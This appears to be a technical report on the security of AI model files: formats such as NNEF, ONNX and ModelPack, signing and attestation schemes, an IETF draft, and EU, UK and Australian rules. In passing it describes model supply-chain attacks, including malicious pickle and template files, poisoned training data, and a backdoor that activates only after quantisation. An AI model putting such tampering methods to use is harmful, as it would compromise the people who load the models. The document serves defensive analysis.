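The group belongs to IEEE's committee on data compression, and the IEEE keywords for the standard include model compression and convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A separate standard for large pre-trained models is still in development. The 2021 standard therefore probably was not designed with today's language models in mind.

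The public summary does not mention security, but one catalogue entry for the IEEE standard lists ISO/IEC 14888-3, which defines digital signature methods, as a reference. Another IEEE entry lists RFC 2437, a 1998 specification for encrypting and signing with RSA that was first replaced in 2003. The packaging format therefore probably supports signatures and may support encryption. The references don't show which files a signature covers or how a user finds the right public key, and both points have caused problems in other formats.

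The standard is 226 pages long and costs €151.20 before tax, while the ONNX, GGUF and safetensors specifications are free to read. The price is small for a company but an obstacle for volunteers, who write much of the software that reads model files. IEEE's pages list no products that use the standard, though companies may use it without announcing it.

### NNEF and the success of ONNX

Khronos is best known for graphics standards such as Vulkan and WebGL. In December 2017 it released a provisional version of the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF), which it hoped would work across all the main frameworks (Oh, 2017, *Khronos Group Launches the Neural Network Exchange Format*). The final version followed in 2018. *Khronos Releases NNEF 1.0 Standard For Optimized Deployment of Trained Neural Networks* (Khronos Group, 2018) presents it as a way for hardware makers to run models on "diverse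 edge devices", which include phones and cameras.

Like ONNX, NNEF stores a computation graph. ONNX writes the graph in a binary format, but NNEF writes it as text. The convolution layer from the ONNX example would look roughly like this, leaving out the setting for the image's edges:

`w = variable(label = 'conv1/weight', shape = [128,1,5,5]);`
`b = variable(label = 'conv1/extra', shape = [1,128]);`
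`output = relu(conv(image, w, b));`

Khronos Group's *NNEF 1.0.4* stores each tensor in its own file. A program reads the tensor labeled `conv1/weight` from the file `weight.dat` in the folder `conv1`. That file starts with a 128-byte header, which gives the tensor's shape and number type, followed by 12,800 bytes of weights.

With this layout, a person can read the graph without special software and compare two versions line by line. A developer can replace one tensor without rewriting the rest, and the 2 GB limit on an ONNX file does not apply.

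NNEF defines each operation as if numbers had infinite precision and treats quantisation settings as hints that a program may ignore, so two programs can both follow the specification and give different answers. NNEF also has no signature. Khronos recommends bundling the files in a tar archive and leaves any encryption to whatever archive the developer chooses.

Khronos Group's *NNEF Introduction* contrasts NNEF's stable operators with ONNX's changing operator set and broader range of software. Stability should make a format easier to support, but NNEF did not keep up with new kinds of model. Sonos' *Why Use NNEF?* criticizes the format for being designed mainly for images and requiring every tensor to have a fixed shape. Sonos, an audio company, therefore added its own extensions to NNEF in tract, its program for running models. Files that use those extensions may not work anywhere else.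 ONNX's frequent changes also cause compatibility problems, but they become part of the shared standard.

The available software probably mattered even more. According to Sonos, tract is the only dedicated program for running models that supports NNEF directly. Khronos's tools convert models from TensorFlow and ONNX but not directly from PyTorch, and NNEF has no test suite. Facebook, one of the companies behind ONNX, also developed PyTorch, so PyTorch users soon had a way to export their models to ONNX. Even Sonos, whose own software depends on NNEF, calls ONNX "mature, widely adopted".

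The *Khronos NNEF Registry* lists 1.0.5, dated 16 February 2022, as the current version, and version 2.0 is still in development. The sample graph in Khronos's introduction uses a keyword, `param`, that is not in the 1.0.4 grammar. Regular users or a test suite would probably have caught the mistake.

### Packaging models like containers

A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Companies keep containers in registries such as Docker Hub, and the Open Container Initiative (OCI) maintains the standard format for them. ModelPack uses the same format and registries for models.

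Each package has a manifest, a JSON file that lists the contents as "layers". For each layer, the manifest gives a type, a size and a SHA-256 hash. The three-file model from the OMS example could have these layers:

| File | Type of layer | Start of the hash | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | Weights | 2cf24dba | 5 |
| `config.json` | Configuration | ca978112 | 1 |
| `tokenizer.json` | Configuration | 3e23e816 | 1 |

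Real packages work the same way. Docker, the company that popularised containers, shows a manifest for Google's Gemma 3 in a post about its own model format. The manifest lists two layers, a 2.5 GB GGUF file and an 8,346-byte licence.

The manifest's own hash identifies the whole package, so a user who knows the right one can detect a change to any file.

KitOps, an open-source packaging tool, checks every layer's hash against the manifest when a user downloads or unpacks a model. This catches damaged files, but the manifest usually comes from the same registry as the model. Users also tend to request a package by a label such as `v1`, not by its hash. Unless the registry locks the label, someone with access can move it to a new manifest with new files, and every hash will still match. KitOps describes its packages as "tamper-proof", but this is true only for users who already know the manifest's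 hash or check a signature.

A developer signs a package by signing its manifest with a tool such as Sigstore's Cosign. The registry can store the signature as a separate item that points to the manifest's hash. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024) describes two additions that standardise this. A field called `subject` records which package a signature belongs to, and a new request lets users list everything attached to that package in the registry.

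Anyone with permission can add a test report or other attestation later without changing the model or its existing signatures. The OMS developers are still working out how to do this. The registry supplies the list of attachments, so a compromised registry could leave out an unwelcome report. Older registries do not support the list, so the signing tools have to maintain it themselves. If two people attach something at once, one entry may overwrite the other.

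Signing the manifest also helps people who need only part of a model. They can check the signature, download just the safetensors weights and compare that layer with its hash, whereas the OMS tool needs every file by default.

*Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes how the Harbor registry can refuse to supply a package until it has verified the signature. According to the paper, this prevents "model poisoning attacks". This check can stop someone from replacing a signed model, but not from poisoning the training data before the developer signs. KitOps leaves it to each company to block unsigned packages.

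CoSAI objected that Notary, another system for signing containers, does not scale to large models. The objection looks weak for packages like these, since Notary signs only a short manifest and the registry already needs the hashes. The need for container tools is still an obstacle.

### A shared package with any model inside

ModelPack (2025) treats the files in a package as "opaque binaries", so the specification does not define their contents. A package can hold safetensors, GGUF, ONNX or pickle files, or a CryptoTensors file with encrypted weights. This lets companies use one set of tools to store and sign all their models. It also means a valid package can contain a pickle file with malicious code or a GGUF file with a malicious template.

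Packaging a model with ModelPack does not make the model itself more portable. A program that reads only safetensors still cannot run a GGUF model that comes in a ModelPack package. Docker and ModelPack share only the package format, although CNCF's *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) says that Docker's support for the specification achieves "true model interoperability".

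The Docker and ModelPack package formats name layer types differently, so the same GGUF file has a different manifest in each. Converting a package from one format to the other would break a signature on the manifest, even though the model is unchanged. Docker's program for running models can now create ModelPack packages, and Docker's *modelpack* (2026) describes support for running them without conversion. KitOps handles both ModelPack and its own older format.

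Docker's format stores each layer as a single uncompressed file, so a model file's hash in the manifest is the same as the hash of the original file. A user could compare this hash with a hash in the developer's OMS signature. The comparison is useful when Hugging Face converts a model to Docker's format on request, because the developer has not signed the new manifest.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes, accepted ModelPack in May 2025 at the Sandbox level, its entry level for early projects. CNCF's *ModelPack* lists 268 contributors from 97 organisations, and the maintainers include people from Red Hat and Ant. These figures show interest among developers but don't measure how many companies use the format. Signing methods exist, but according to the abstract for the DevConf.CZ talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), developers "almost never"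 sign AI models, though they do sign containers.

### The IETF draft

OMS and ModelPack signatures mainly protect a finished model. In March 2026, Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed covering everything from the training data to the model's answers. The proposal has up to five signed records, each containing the hash of the one before:

| Record | What the signer states |
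|---|---|
| Training data | A single hash for all the documents, with claims about licences and screening |
| Weights | The hash of the weights |
| Quantisation, if any | The hashes of the original and quantised versions, and the rounding error in each layer |
| Deployment | Which weights a server runs, and which key will sign its answers |
| Answer | The hashes of the prompt, the answer and the weights |

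The training record uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. For four documents, A to D, the developer hashes each one, then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. Hashing those two together gives the final hash, called the root. To prove that C was on the list, the developer reveals C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. An auditor can then recompute the root without seeing the other documents. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, a proof would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

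This proves that a document was on the developer's list, but not that the developer trained the model on the listed documents, or only on them. The statements about licences and screening also rest only on the developer's word.

For weights, Sharif's draft hashes the tensors rather than the file. Unlike an OMS signature, a hash of the numbers alone could stay valid after a conversion from pickle to safetensors, which would be an improvement. But everyone would have to arrange the tensors in the same order, and the draft requires a "canonical order" without defining one.

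The hash also leaves out each tensor's name and shape. If an attacker relabelled the 2×2 example tensor as four rows of one number, the hash would stay the same because the 16 bytes would not change. The hash does not cover the configuration, chat template or Python code either, where several of the 2026 attacks took place. For quantised models, however, the draft requires a hash of the whole file, so the record for a GGUF model would cover its template.

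For quantised models, the converter must also record the largest and average rounding error in each layer. Users should reject a model whose errors are too high, though Sharif leaves the limits to implementers of the draft. This check could expose a converter who altered the weights heavily, but a user without the original weights would have to trust the converter's own figures.

The check would probably miss the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated. That attack only moves weights closer to their quantised values, so the rounding errors would look normal or even unusually small. The draft lists this kind of attack as a threat and quotes their result for insecure code as a general success rate.

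The draft's sample figures are also impossible. For one layer, they list a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003, but the mean squared error cannot exceed the square of the largest error, which is 0.00000144. This suggests that Sharif had not tried the check on a real model.

The deployment and answer records have a similar gap. A company could secretly switch to a cheaper model and keep signing answers with the hash of the old weights. Evidence from the server's hardware might reveal the switch, and the deployment record has a field for that evidence, but Sharif's steps for checking the full chain never use the field. They also skip the quantisation record.

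Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and submitting one does not make it a standard. Sharif, who works for the security company CyberSecAI, marked this draft as intended for the standards track, which reflects the author's aim rather than an IETF decision. The draft expired on 2 October 2026, and no newer version appears to have replaced it.

### Formal standards and working code

The most widely used formats came with software that solved an immediate problem. Safetensors came with a small library, GGUF with llama.cpp, and ONNX with the backing of companies that made frameworks. The OMS developers also released a working tool before the specification. NNEF had a careful specification and the backing of a well-known standards body, but few programs could use it.

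Test versions of OCI's 1.1 release included a new kind of manifest for items other than containers. Developers began publishing packages with it before registries had been updated, but existing registries reject manifests they do not recognise. OCI dropped the new manifest and instead gave the existing one extra fields that older registries could ignore. As a result, companies can store ModelPack packages in registries they already have.

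These cases do not show that formal standards are a bad idea. NNEF also had a narrower purpose than ONNX and less help from framework developers, so its formal origins may have had little effect on the outcome. Relying on code alone also causes problems. For example, the official safetensors library does not enforce one of the format's header rules.

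## What laws and official guidance require of model files

The main EU and UK rules on AI security do not require developers to use a particular file format or to sign their models. The EU's AI Act is binding but does not specify a technique, and its cybersecurity article does not apply until December 2027. Official guidance is more specific but voluntary.

The table compares that article with three other texts: the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025); ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard based on the UK code; and guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) co-signed.

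| | AI Act, Article 15 | UK government code and ETSI standard | Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
| File format | Not named | Not named | Formats that cannot run code, "where possible" |
| Hash | Not named | Required of those who follow the text | Recommended |
| Signature | Not named | Not named | Recommended |
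| Encryption of weights | Not named | "Proportionate protections" if weights are confidential | Not named |
| Record of origin | Not named | Audit trail and sources of public training data | Recommended |

### The AI Act's cybersecurity article

Article 15 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that assesses loan applications. Paragraph 5, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5*, requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance". This must include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality. *AI contracts*, a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that the measures need only be appropriate to the risks and circumstances.

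Article 15 lets a bank choose how to meet this duty. The bank could meet part of it by checking the signature on a model it downloads. It could also test the model and restrict who can change the files.

The duty in Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, and a model is not a system by itself, according to *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the proposed law by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A developer who only publishes weights on a hub therefore has no direct duty under the article, even if a bank later uses them.

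Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

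The missing standards could supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on cybersecurity, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. Its stated scope repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word, so it doesn't show whether companies will have to check hashes or signatures. If the final version includes model signing, many companies would probably adopt the practice to gain the presumption of compliance.

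### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice or in another way.

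The security measures in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) concern only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must have "an adequate level of cybersecurity" to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection against insiders and protection of "unreleased model parameters" among the measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a template on its website, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), that includes encryption of unreleased weights.

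These measures protect weights that a company wants to keep secret, but they do not help users check whether a downloaded copy of a published model is genuine.

The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect" because following one does not create a presumption of compliance. Providers can still rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate.

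### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including apps that come with a model. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect programs and data against unauthorised changes and list at least the main software components of each product. The Act does not name a model format or require a signature on a model file.

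Garberding (2026) explains in a university presentation that an AI system can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and that the Cyber Resilience Act gives more technical detail. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

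A company that sells a phone app with a GGUF model inside would therefore have to protect that file from tampering, for example by checking a signature each time the app starts. A volunteer who converts models and shares them for free would usually have no such duty, because the Act exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### A rule to publish hashes

The UK government published its voluntary code on 31 January 2025. Under provision 8.1.2, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. ETSI, a European standards body, repeated the provision word for word in a December 2025 standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Companies still don't have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires them to.

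In both texts, the hashes are meant to verify the "authenticity" of the components, but an attacker may be able to replace the hash along with the model, as with `onnx.hub`.

Sotiropoulos's official *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* partly solves this problem. It suggests that developers of open models publish SHA-256 hashes on the hub, on their own website and in their Git repository, so that someone who took over only the hub account could not change the other two copies. Users would still have to look up a new hash for every release, whereas one trusted public key would let them check all of a developer's signed models.

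The UK government counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a volunteer who converts a model to GGUF would need to publish a hash of the new file to comply with the code. The code probably doesn't cover organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them, which seems to exclude many hubs. ETSI does not define "model component", so a developer might publish a hash of the weights but not of the chat template or Python code.

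Another provision requires developers and companies that deploy AI to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. If they test the quantised file itself, they might catch a model that misbehaves only after quantisation, a problem that hashes and signatures cannot detect.

### Guidance backed by the NSA

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies from seven other countries co-signed it, including the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

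This guidance comes closest to a rule about formats. It recommends "non-executable weight formats or immutable graph formats", along with safe loading options such as weights-only. Safetensors fits the first description, and ONNX probably fits the second. PyTorch's weights-only setting also rejects many harmless models, so the agencies' claim that these methods "rarely have significant downsides" is too optimistic for people who depend on pickle.

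The agencies also recommend checking models with hashes and digital signatures, but warn that these cannot detect changes made before publication. They advise companies to keep a register of the exact versions they have tested and approved.

The agencies also suggest pruning (removing some weights), compressing or further training a model before use, to disrupt malware hidden in the weights. Any of these changes invalidates the original signature. Quantisation, a common form of compression, also activates the hidden behaviour in Egashira and colleagues' attack. A company that follows this advice should verify the signature before altering the model, then test the altered model and sign it again.

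The agencies match most of the risks in their guidance to a list of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. The list puts malicious model files and hidden malware in the same category. It helps companies describe a threat but does not set rules for model files.

### What a component inventory proves

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. The UK government cites work on SBOMs by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as a reference for securing AI supply chains. But Sotiropoulos warns that ordinary SBOMs cover software libraries, not models or datasets, so a company's complete SBOM for an app could omit the model inside it.

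Two common inventory standards now have sections for AI. According to Garberding, CycloneDX's machine learning version dates from June 2023 and includes details such as the model's architecture, settings, datasets and performance. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and datasets.

CycloneDX's *Integrity Verification* explains how an inventory can link a component to its hash. An entry for the `model.safetensors` file in the OMS example would include something like this, with the hash shortened:

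`{"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "model.safetensors", "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "2cf24dba…"}]}`

A recipient can check some parts of an inventory more easily than others:

| Information | How a recipient could check it |
|---|---|
| Hash | Hash the file and compare |
| Architecture | Compare it with the configuration and the tensors' shapes |
| Test score | Repeat the test, if the data is available |
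| Training data | Usually impossible from the file alone |

The hash ties the inventory to one exact file, but someone who edits the file can also edit an unsigned inventory to match. CycloneDX treats signing as a separate step. Sotiropoulos suggests that even a small organisation releasing an open model should publish a signed inventory. The signature would show who made the claims about training data, but it would not show whether they are true.

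The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells companies to look for models with an AI bill of materials that lists training data sources and known limitations. The centre does not set out a full list of minimum contents, so suppliers could differ on whether they include a hash.

### Rules set by buyers and platforms

Companies can impose stricter rules than governments do. Microsoft, for example, requires the safetensors format for Hugging Face models imported into its cloud. This keeps out weights saved in pickle format, but not altered weights in safetensors files.

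In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, Brandes (2026) describes how institutions decide whether to let in outside software and models. Downloading directly from Hugging Face is common for experiments, but companies tend to use scanning, approved catalogues or managed services for production. Brandes proposes scoring four things from 0 to 3: how much power the file will have, how precisely the company has identified it, how well the company controls its delivery route, and how quickly the company can withdraw it. Under this proposal, each of the last three scores should be at least as high as the first.

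Suppose a bank wanted to run the fake Llama 3.2 model that JFrog found, with `trust_remote_code` on, in production. The model would score 3 for power because it could run its own code there. It would score 1 for identity if the bank identified it only by its repository name, and 0 for route if the bank downloaded it straight from the internet. The bank should therefore refuse it. Pinning the exact version would raise the identity score to 2, and a verified signature from a trusted publisher could raise it to 3. The bank could also reduce the model's power by testing it in an isolated environment without passwords or customer data.

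Brandes derived this scale from six kinds of outside software and models. The scale is a sensible way for buyers to set rules, but it does not show how many already require signatures.

### Should the law require a format or a signature?

The case for legally requiring signatures is strongest for models that many people modify and redistribute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that this often happens with open models, sometimes across several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for any harm. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If everyone who changed a model had to sign a record of what they did, investigators could trace a problem to its source. Voluntary signing has not achieved this because few developers sign their models.

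Casper and colleagues treat tracing a model's origin as an unsolved technical problem, so a law requiring complete records now might demand more than current tools can do. Public support for such a law is also unclear. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed its plan, but the plan was for a voluntary code and a standard.

A law could also lock in a poor choice. ONNX's specification still calls for SHA-1 checksums despite their known weakness, and a law would probably be harder to update. A required format would create the same problem on a larger scale, because no current format suits every kind of model. EU lawmakers have been cautious about detailed rules for similar reasons. In the July 2026 changes, they removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through binding legal acts, arguing that it should set uniform conditions "only where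 strictly necessary".

The burden on small developers depends on what the law requires. Publishing a hash takes one command. Signing is harder, because the developer must protect a key or an account, and Sigstore's public log would reveal the identity of a developer who wanted to stay anonymous. Documenting all the training data could take far more work. *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* says the UK government added a guide after its consultation to help small companies in particular. In that guide, Sotiropoulos exempts small developers of open models from formal supply-chain frameworks but still expects them to publish hashes.

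A signing requirement for everyone who uploads a model would do little against criminals, who could sign malicious files from their own accounts. It would make more sense to require companies that run high-risk systems to verify every model before loading it. These companies have more resources than volunteer developers, and the rule would work with any file format. If a developer had not signed a model, the company could test it, sign the approved copy itself and take responsibility for that decision.

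## What a shared standard would have to specify

Someone who downloads a model needs to open it safely, run it correctly and know who made it. No current format or signing tool takes care of all three:

| | Can loading run code? | What is portable | What is signed | What is encrypted | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes, unless a restricted loader blocks it | Python objects, if the recipient has the same code | Nothing | Nothing | Python's developers |
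| Safetensors | Not by design, but code files beside it can run | Weights | Nothing | Nothing | PyTorch Foundation |
| ONNX | Not by design, but custom operators need outside code | Weights and graph | Nothing | Nothing | LF AI & Data |
| GGUF | Not by design, apart from restricted chat templates | Weights, tokenizer, template and settings | Nothing | Nothing | The ggml project |
| OMS | Depends on the model's format | The signature, which works with any format | Every file in the folder, except Git files | Nothing | OpenSSF |
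| CryptoTensors | Same as safetensors | Weights, for users with the key and the library | The header | The tensors the developer chooses | Its own developers |
| ModelPack | Depends on the files inside | The package, but not the model | The package's manifest, using another tool | Nothing | CNCF |

The PyTorch Foundation, LF AI & Data, OpenSSF and CNCF are all part of the Linux Foundation, so a shared standard would not need a new organisation to run it. The standard would have to specify what happens to signatures as a model passes from one person to the next.

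### One model from release to loading

Suppose a lab releases a language model as a folder of safetensors, configuration and tokenizer files. A software company trains it further on medical text. A volunteer converts the company's version to GGUF and quantises it to 4 bits, and a hospital loads the result. Each of them signs what they produce:

| Step | Earlier signatures, checked against the new files | New signature | Link to the previous step |
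|---|---|---|---|
| Release | None exist | The lab's | None needed, though the lab can sign a record of its training data |
| Fine-tuning | The lab's fails | The company's | An attestation with the hash of the lab's manifest |
| Conversion to 16-bit GGUF | The lab's and the company's fail | The volunteer's | An attestation with the hash of the company's manifest |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | All fail | The volunteer's, on the new file | An attestation with the hash of the 16-bit file and the settings used |
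| Loading | The volunteer's verifies | The hospital's, if it approves the model | An approval with the hash of the file it tested |

The lab's signature still verifies on the lab's own files, but the hospital doesn't have those files. It can only follow the attestations back from the 4-bit file to the 16-bit file, then to the company's model, and then to the lab's. Each attestation is a claim by whoever signed it. The hospital could check the quantisation by repeating it, if the volunteer recorded every setting. It could not repeat the fine-tuning without the company's data, so it has to trust the company's attestation for that step.

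The company could keep the lab's signature valid by publishing its changes as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a program applies to the original model. The lab's files would stay the same, and the company would sign only the adapter and the original model's hash.

The hospital's server would not have to check this whole history before running the model. In ralphbean's proposal for OMS, a security team verifies the earlier attestations and signs a summary. A quality team adds its own test results, and the server checks for both teams' signatures before it starts the model. The proposal lets the security team discard the earlier attestations, but the hospital would do better to archive them, because it would need them to check whether a flaw discovered later in the lab's model affects its own.

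### No unread bytes and no unsigned files

A shared standard should require each format to have a strict grammar, meaning that every byte in a file has a defined purpose and loaders reject anything else. Otherwise a file can carry a hidden program, as the Mir2k GGUF files did at their end. Padding should also have a fixed value, so in the 144-byte GGUF example, a strict loader would check that the 15 padding bytes are all zero. Loaders should reject files with duplicate names, since two programs can otherwise read different models from one safetensors file.

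These rules cannot keep all hidden data out of a model. Someone could hide 875 MB in a model with seven billion weights by changing the last bit of each weight, probably with little effect on the model's answers. The changed weights would still load as ordinary numbers. But another program would have to extract the data, so it is also important to control which code comes with the model.

The signature should cover everything that can affect the output or run on the user's computer, including the chat template, configuration, tokenizer and Python files. JFrog found a fake Llama model with malicious code in a Python file, outside the weights. If a model needs code from elsewhere, such as a custom ONNX operator, the manifest should also include that code's hash.

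Exceptions to this rule need care. In December 2025, ralphbean (2025) proposed that the OMS tool should by default leave out files with names such as those ending in `.sig` or `.sigstore.json`, so that people could add attestations without breaking the model's signature. But an attacker could give any file one of those names, so a loader must never treat a file excluded this way as part of the model. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign instruction files for AI agents and recommends strict checking for production releases, unless there is a documented reason to allow unsigned files.

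### Checking one tensor with a hash tree

A program that needs one tensor from a 65 GB model should not have to hash all 65 GB. *Model Transparency*, securesign's documentation for a version of the OMS tool, describes a design that could hash files, sections of files or individual tensors. So far the tool supports only files and sections.

Sharif's IETF draft uses a hash tree, or Merkle tree, for training documents. The same structure lets a program check a small part of a model against one signed hash, the root. Suppose a model has four blocks of data, containing the letters "a", "b", "c" and "d":

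| Level | What the developer hashes | Start of each hash |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | "a", "b", "c" and "d" | ca978112, 3e23e816, 2e7d2c03, 18ac3e73 |
| Pairs | The hashes of "a" and "b", then those of "c" and "d" | e5a01fee, bffe0b34 |
| Root | The two pair hashes | 14ede5e8 |

The developer signs only the root. To load block "c", a program reads it and computes its hash, 2e7d2c03. The model comes with two other hashes, 18ac3e73 for "d" and e5a01fee for the pair "a" and "b". The program combines 2e7d2c03 with 18ac3e73 to get bffe0b34, then combines e5a01fee with bffe0b34 to get 14ede5e8. This matches the signed root, which shows that "c" is genuine without the program having to read "a", "b" or "d".

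A 65 GB model split into 2 MB blocks would have about 32,500 blocks. With a hash tree, checking one block would take 15 extra hashes, or 480 bytes. A plain list of all the block hashes would still be only about 1 MB, and a list with one hash for each of Qwen3-32B's 707 tensors would be 23 KB. A standard could therefore start with a signed list, which is simpler, and keep trees for much larger models or for programs that fetch small pieces over a network.

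Each tensor's hash should also cover its name, number type and shape, to prevent relabelling. A tree should put one fixed byte in front of each block it hashes and a different one in front of each pair of hashes, so that no one can pass off a pair of hashes as a block of data. The example leaves this out to keep the hashes easy to reproduce.

### An expected signer for each model

The expected signer's identity has to come from outside the model's own files, as the failure of `onnx.hub` showed. IBM publishes the signer's identity for its Granite models on its own website, so an attacker who took over only IBM's hub account could not change it.

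CoSAI recommends that an organisation's software check the signer against the organisation's policy before it checks the files. The policy should state who may sign which models. If the hospital accepted any model signed by either the lab or the volunteer, the volunteer could sign a different model under the lab's name and the hospital's software would load it.

Signers also change their keys, and users should not have to look up each new one by hand. Users of a private Sigstore service first install one trusted file. According to securesign, a system called The Update Framework (TUF) then handles key changes. A similar arrangement could work for model publishers, as long as users get the first file from a reliable source.

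### Withdrawn keys and old versions

A signature doesn't itself show whether the key has since been stolen or the developer has since found a flaw in the model. Sharif's expired draft for the IETF is one of the few proposals that deal with stolen keys. It gives the company a long-lived root key, keys that last for months to sign models, and keys that last for days or weeks to sign a model's answers. If someone steals a key that signs answers, the company removes it from a public list and posts a signed notice, and users must reject answers signed with that key.

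The draft sets out no such procedure for the keys that sign models. It also removes retired keys from the public list, usually 30 days after they are replaced. A key missing from the list could therefore be stolen or just old. This would be a serious problem for models, which people may use for years. Software that rejected every model signed with a missing key would reject good models along with forged ones.

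A standard for models would need separate revocation notices for stolen keys and withdrawn models. A notice about a key would give the date of the theft, so that earlier signatures remained valid. This works only if an independent record, such as Sigstore's public log, shows when each signature was made, because a thief could backdate new signatures. A notice about a model would withdraw only the file with a specific hash, and the developer's key would remain valid.

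Old versions are a related problem because their signatures still verify. Suppose the lab fixes a dangerous chat template by replacing version 1.0 of its model with version 1.1. To stop an attacker from passing off version 1.0 as current, the lab could publish a small signed status record with the current version number, a list of withdrawn hashes and an expiry date. The loader would store the highest version number it had received and reject any record with a lower one. The expiry date would limit how long an attacker could keep supplying an old record. TUF protects software updates in much the same way.

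Someone who needs an old version, for example to repeat an experiment, could request it by its exact hash, and the loader would allow it unless the developer had withdrawn that hash.

Expiry dates cause trouble for computers with no internet connection. If the record lasted seven days, an isolated hospital server that restarted on the eighth day would refuse to load its model until someone brought in a new record. A longer period would avoid some of these failures but give an attacker more time. The hospital can make that choice better than the lab can.

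Developers cannot recall existing copies of an open model, as Casper and colleagues note, so a withdrawal notice would help only people whose software checks for it.

### Signed links to parent models

The attestations that connect one version of a model to the next should follow a common structure. CoSAI suggests a claim by a named signer that a model came from a certain process and certain inputs. For a quantised model, the claim should include everything needed to repeat the conversion. Sharif adds a hash of the conversion program, which would help if someone had tampered with the converter. The standard should allow a model to have several parents, since developers sometimes merge models.

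Many of these chains will have gaps, because most developers do not sign their models. CoSAI expects software to keep whatever partial checks are possible when an earlier developer provides no record. The software should then show where the signed history begins. If the company in the example had not signed its model, the hospital should see that only the volunteer's steps have a signed record, which a single "verified" label would hide.

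Signed links also cannot stop someone from hiding a model's true parent. Someone could fine-tune a withdrawn model, sign the result and present it as original work. The links are most useful for tracing problems when people keep honest records.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out a private key from its public key. This would break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods, such as Ed25519 and ECDSA, that most model signatures use today. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampering with training data, warns that attackers could save signed manifests now and forge new ones later. But an attacker would need only the public key, which they could get at any time. The forgery would succeed if users' software still accepted the old method.

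The hashes are much safer. A quantum computer could search for a file that matches a SHA-256 hash faster than an ordinary computer, but it would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far out of reach. A standard can therefore keep SHA-256 and replace only the signature method. The leading replacement is ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) compares the sizes:

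| Method | Signature | Public key |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256, Sigstore's usual method | 70–72 bytes | 65 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes |

An extra 3 KB is negligible for a model of many gigabytes, but it adds up in a public log that stores signatures for many projects. Transparency.dev Summit's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a plan to redesign Sigstore around its log, partly for this reason.

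Governments have begun to set dates for the change to quantum-resistant signatures. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 22 June, calls large quantum computers a significant threat to widely used cryptography. Cybersecurity Dive reports that US agencies have until 31 December 2031 to adopt quantum-resistant signatures in their most important systems. Sigstore (2025) cites an earlier NIST draft that would deprecate the old methods by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. Sigstore advises ordinary internet users not to be very worried yet.

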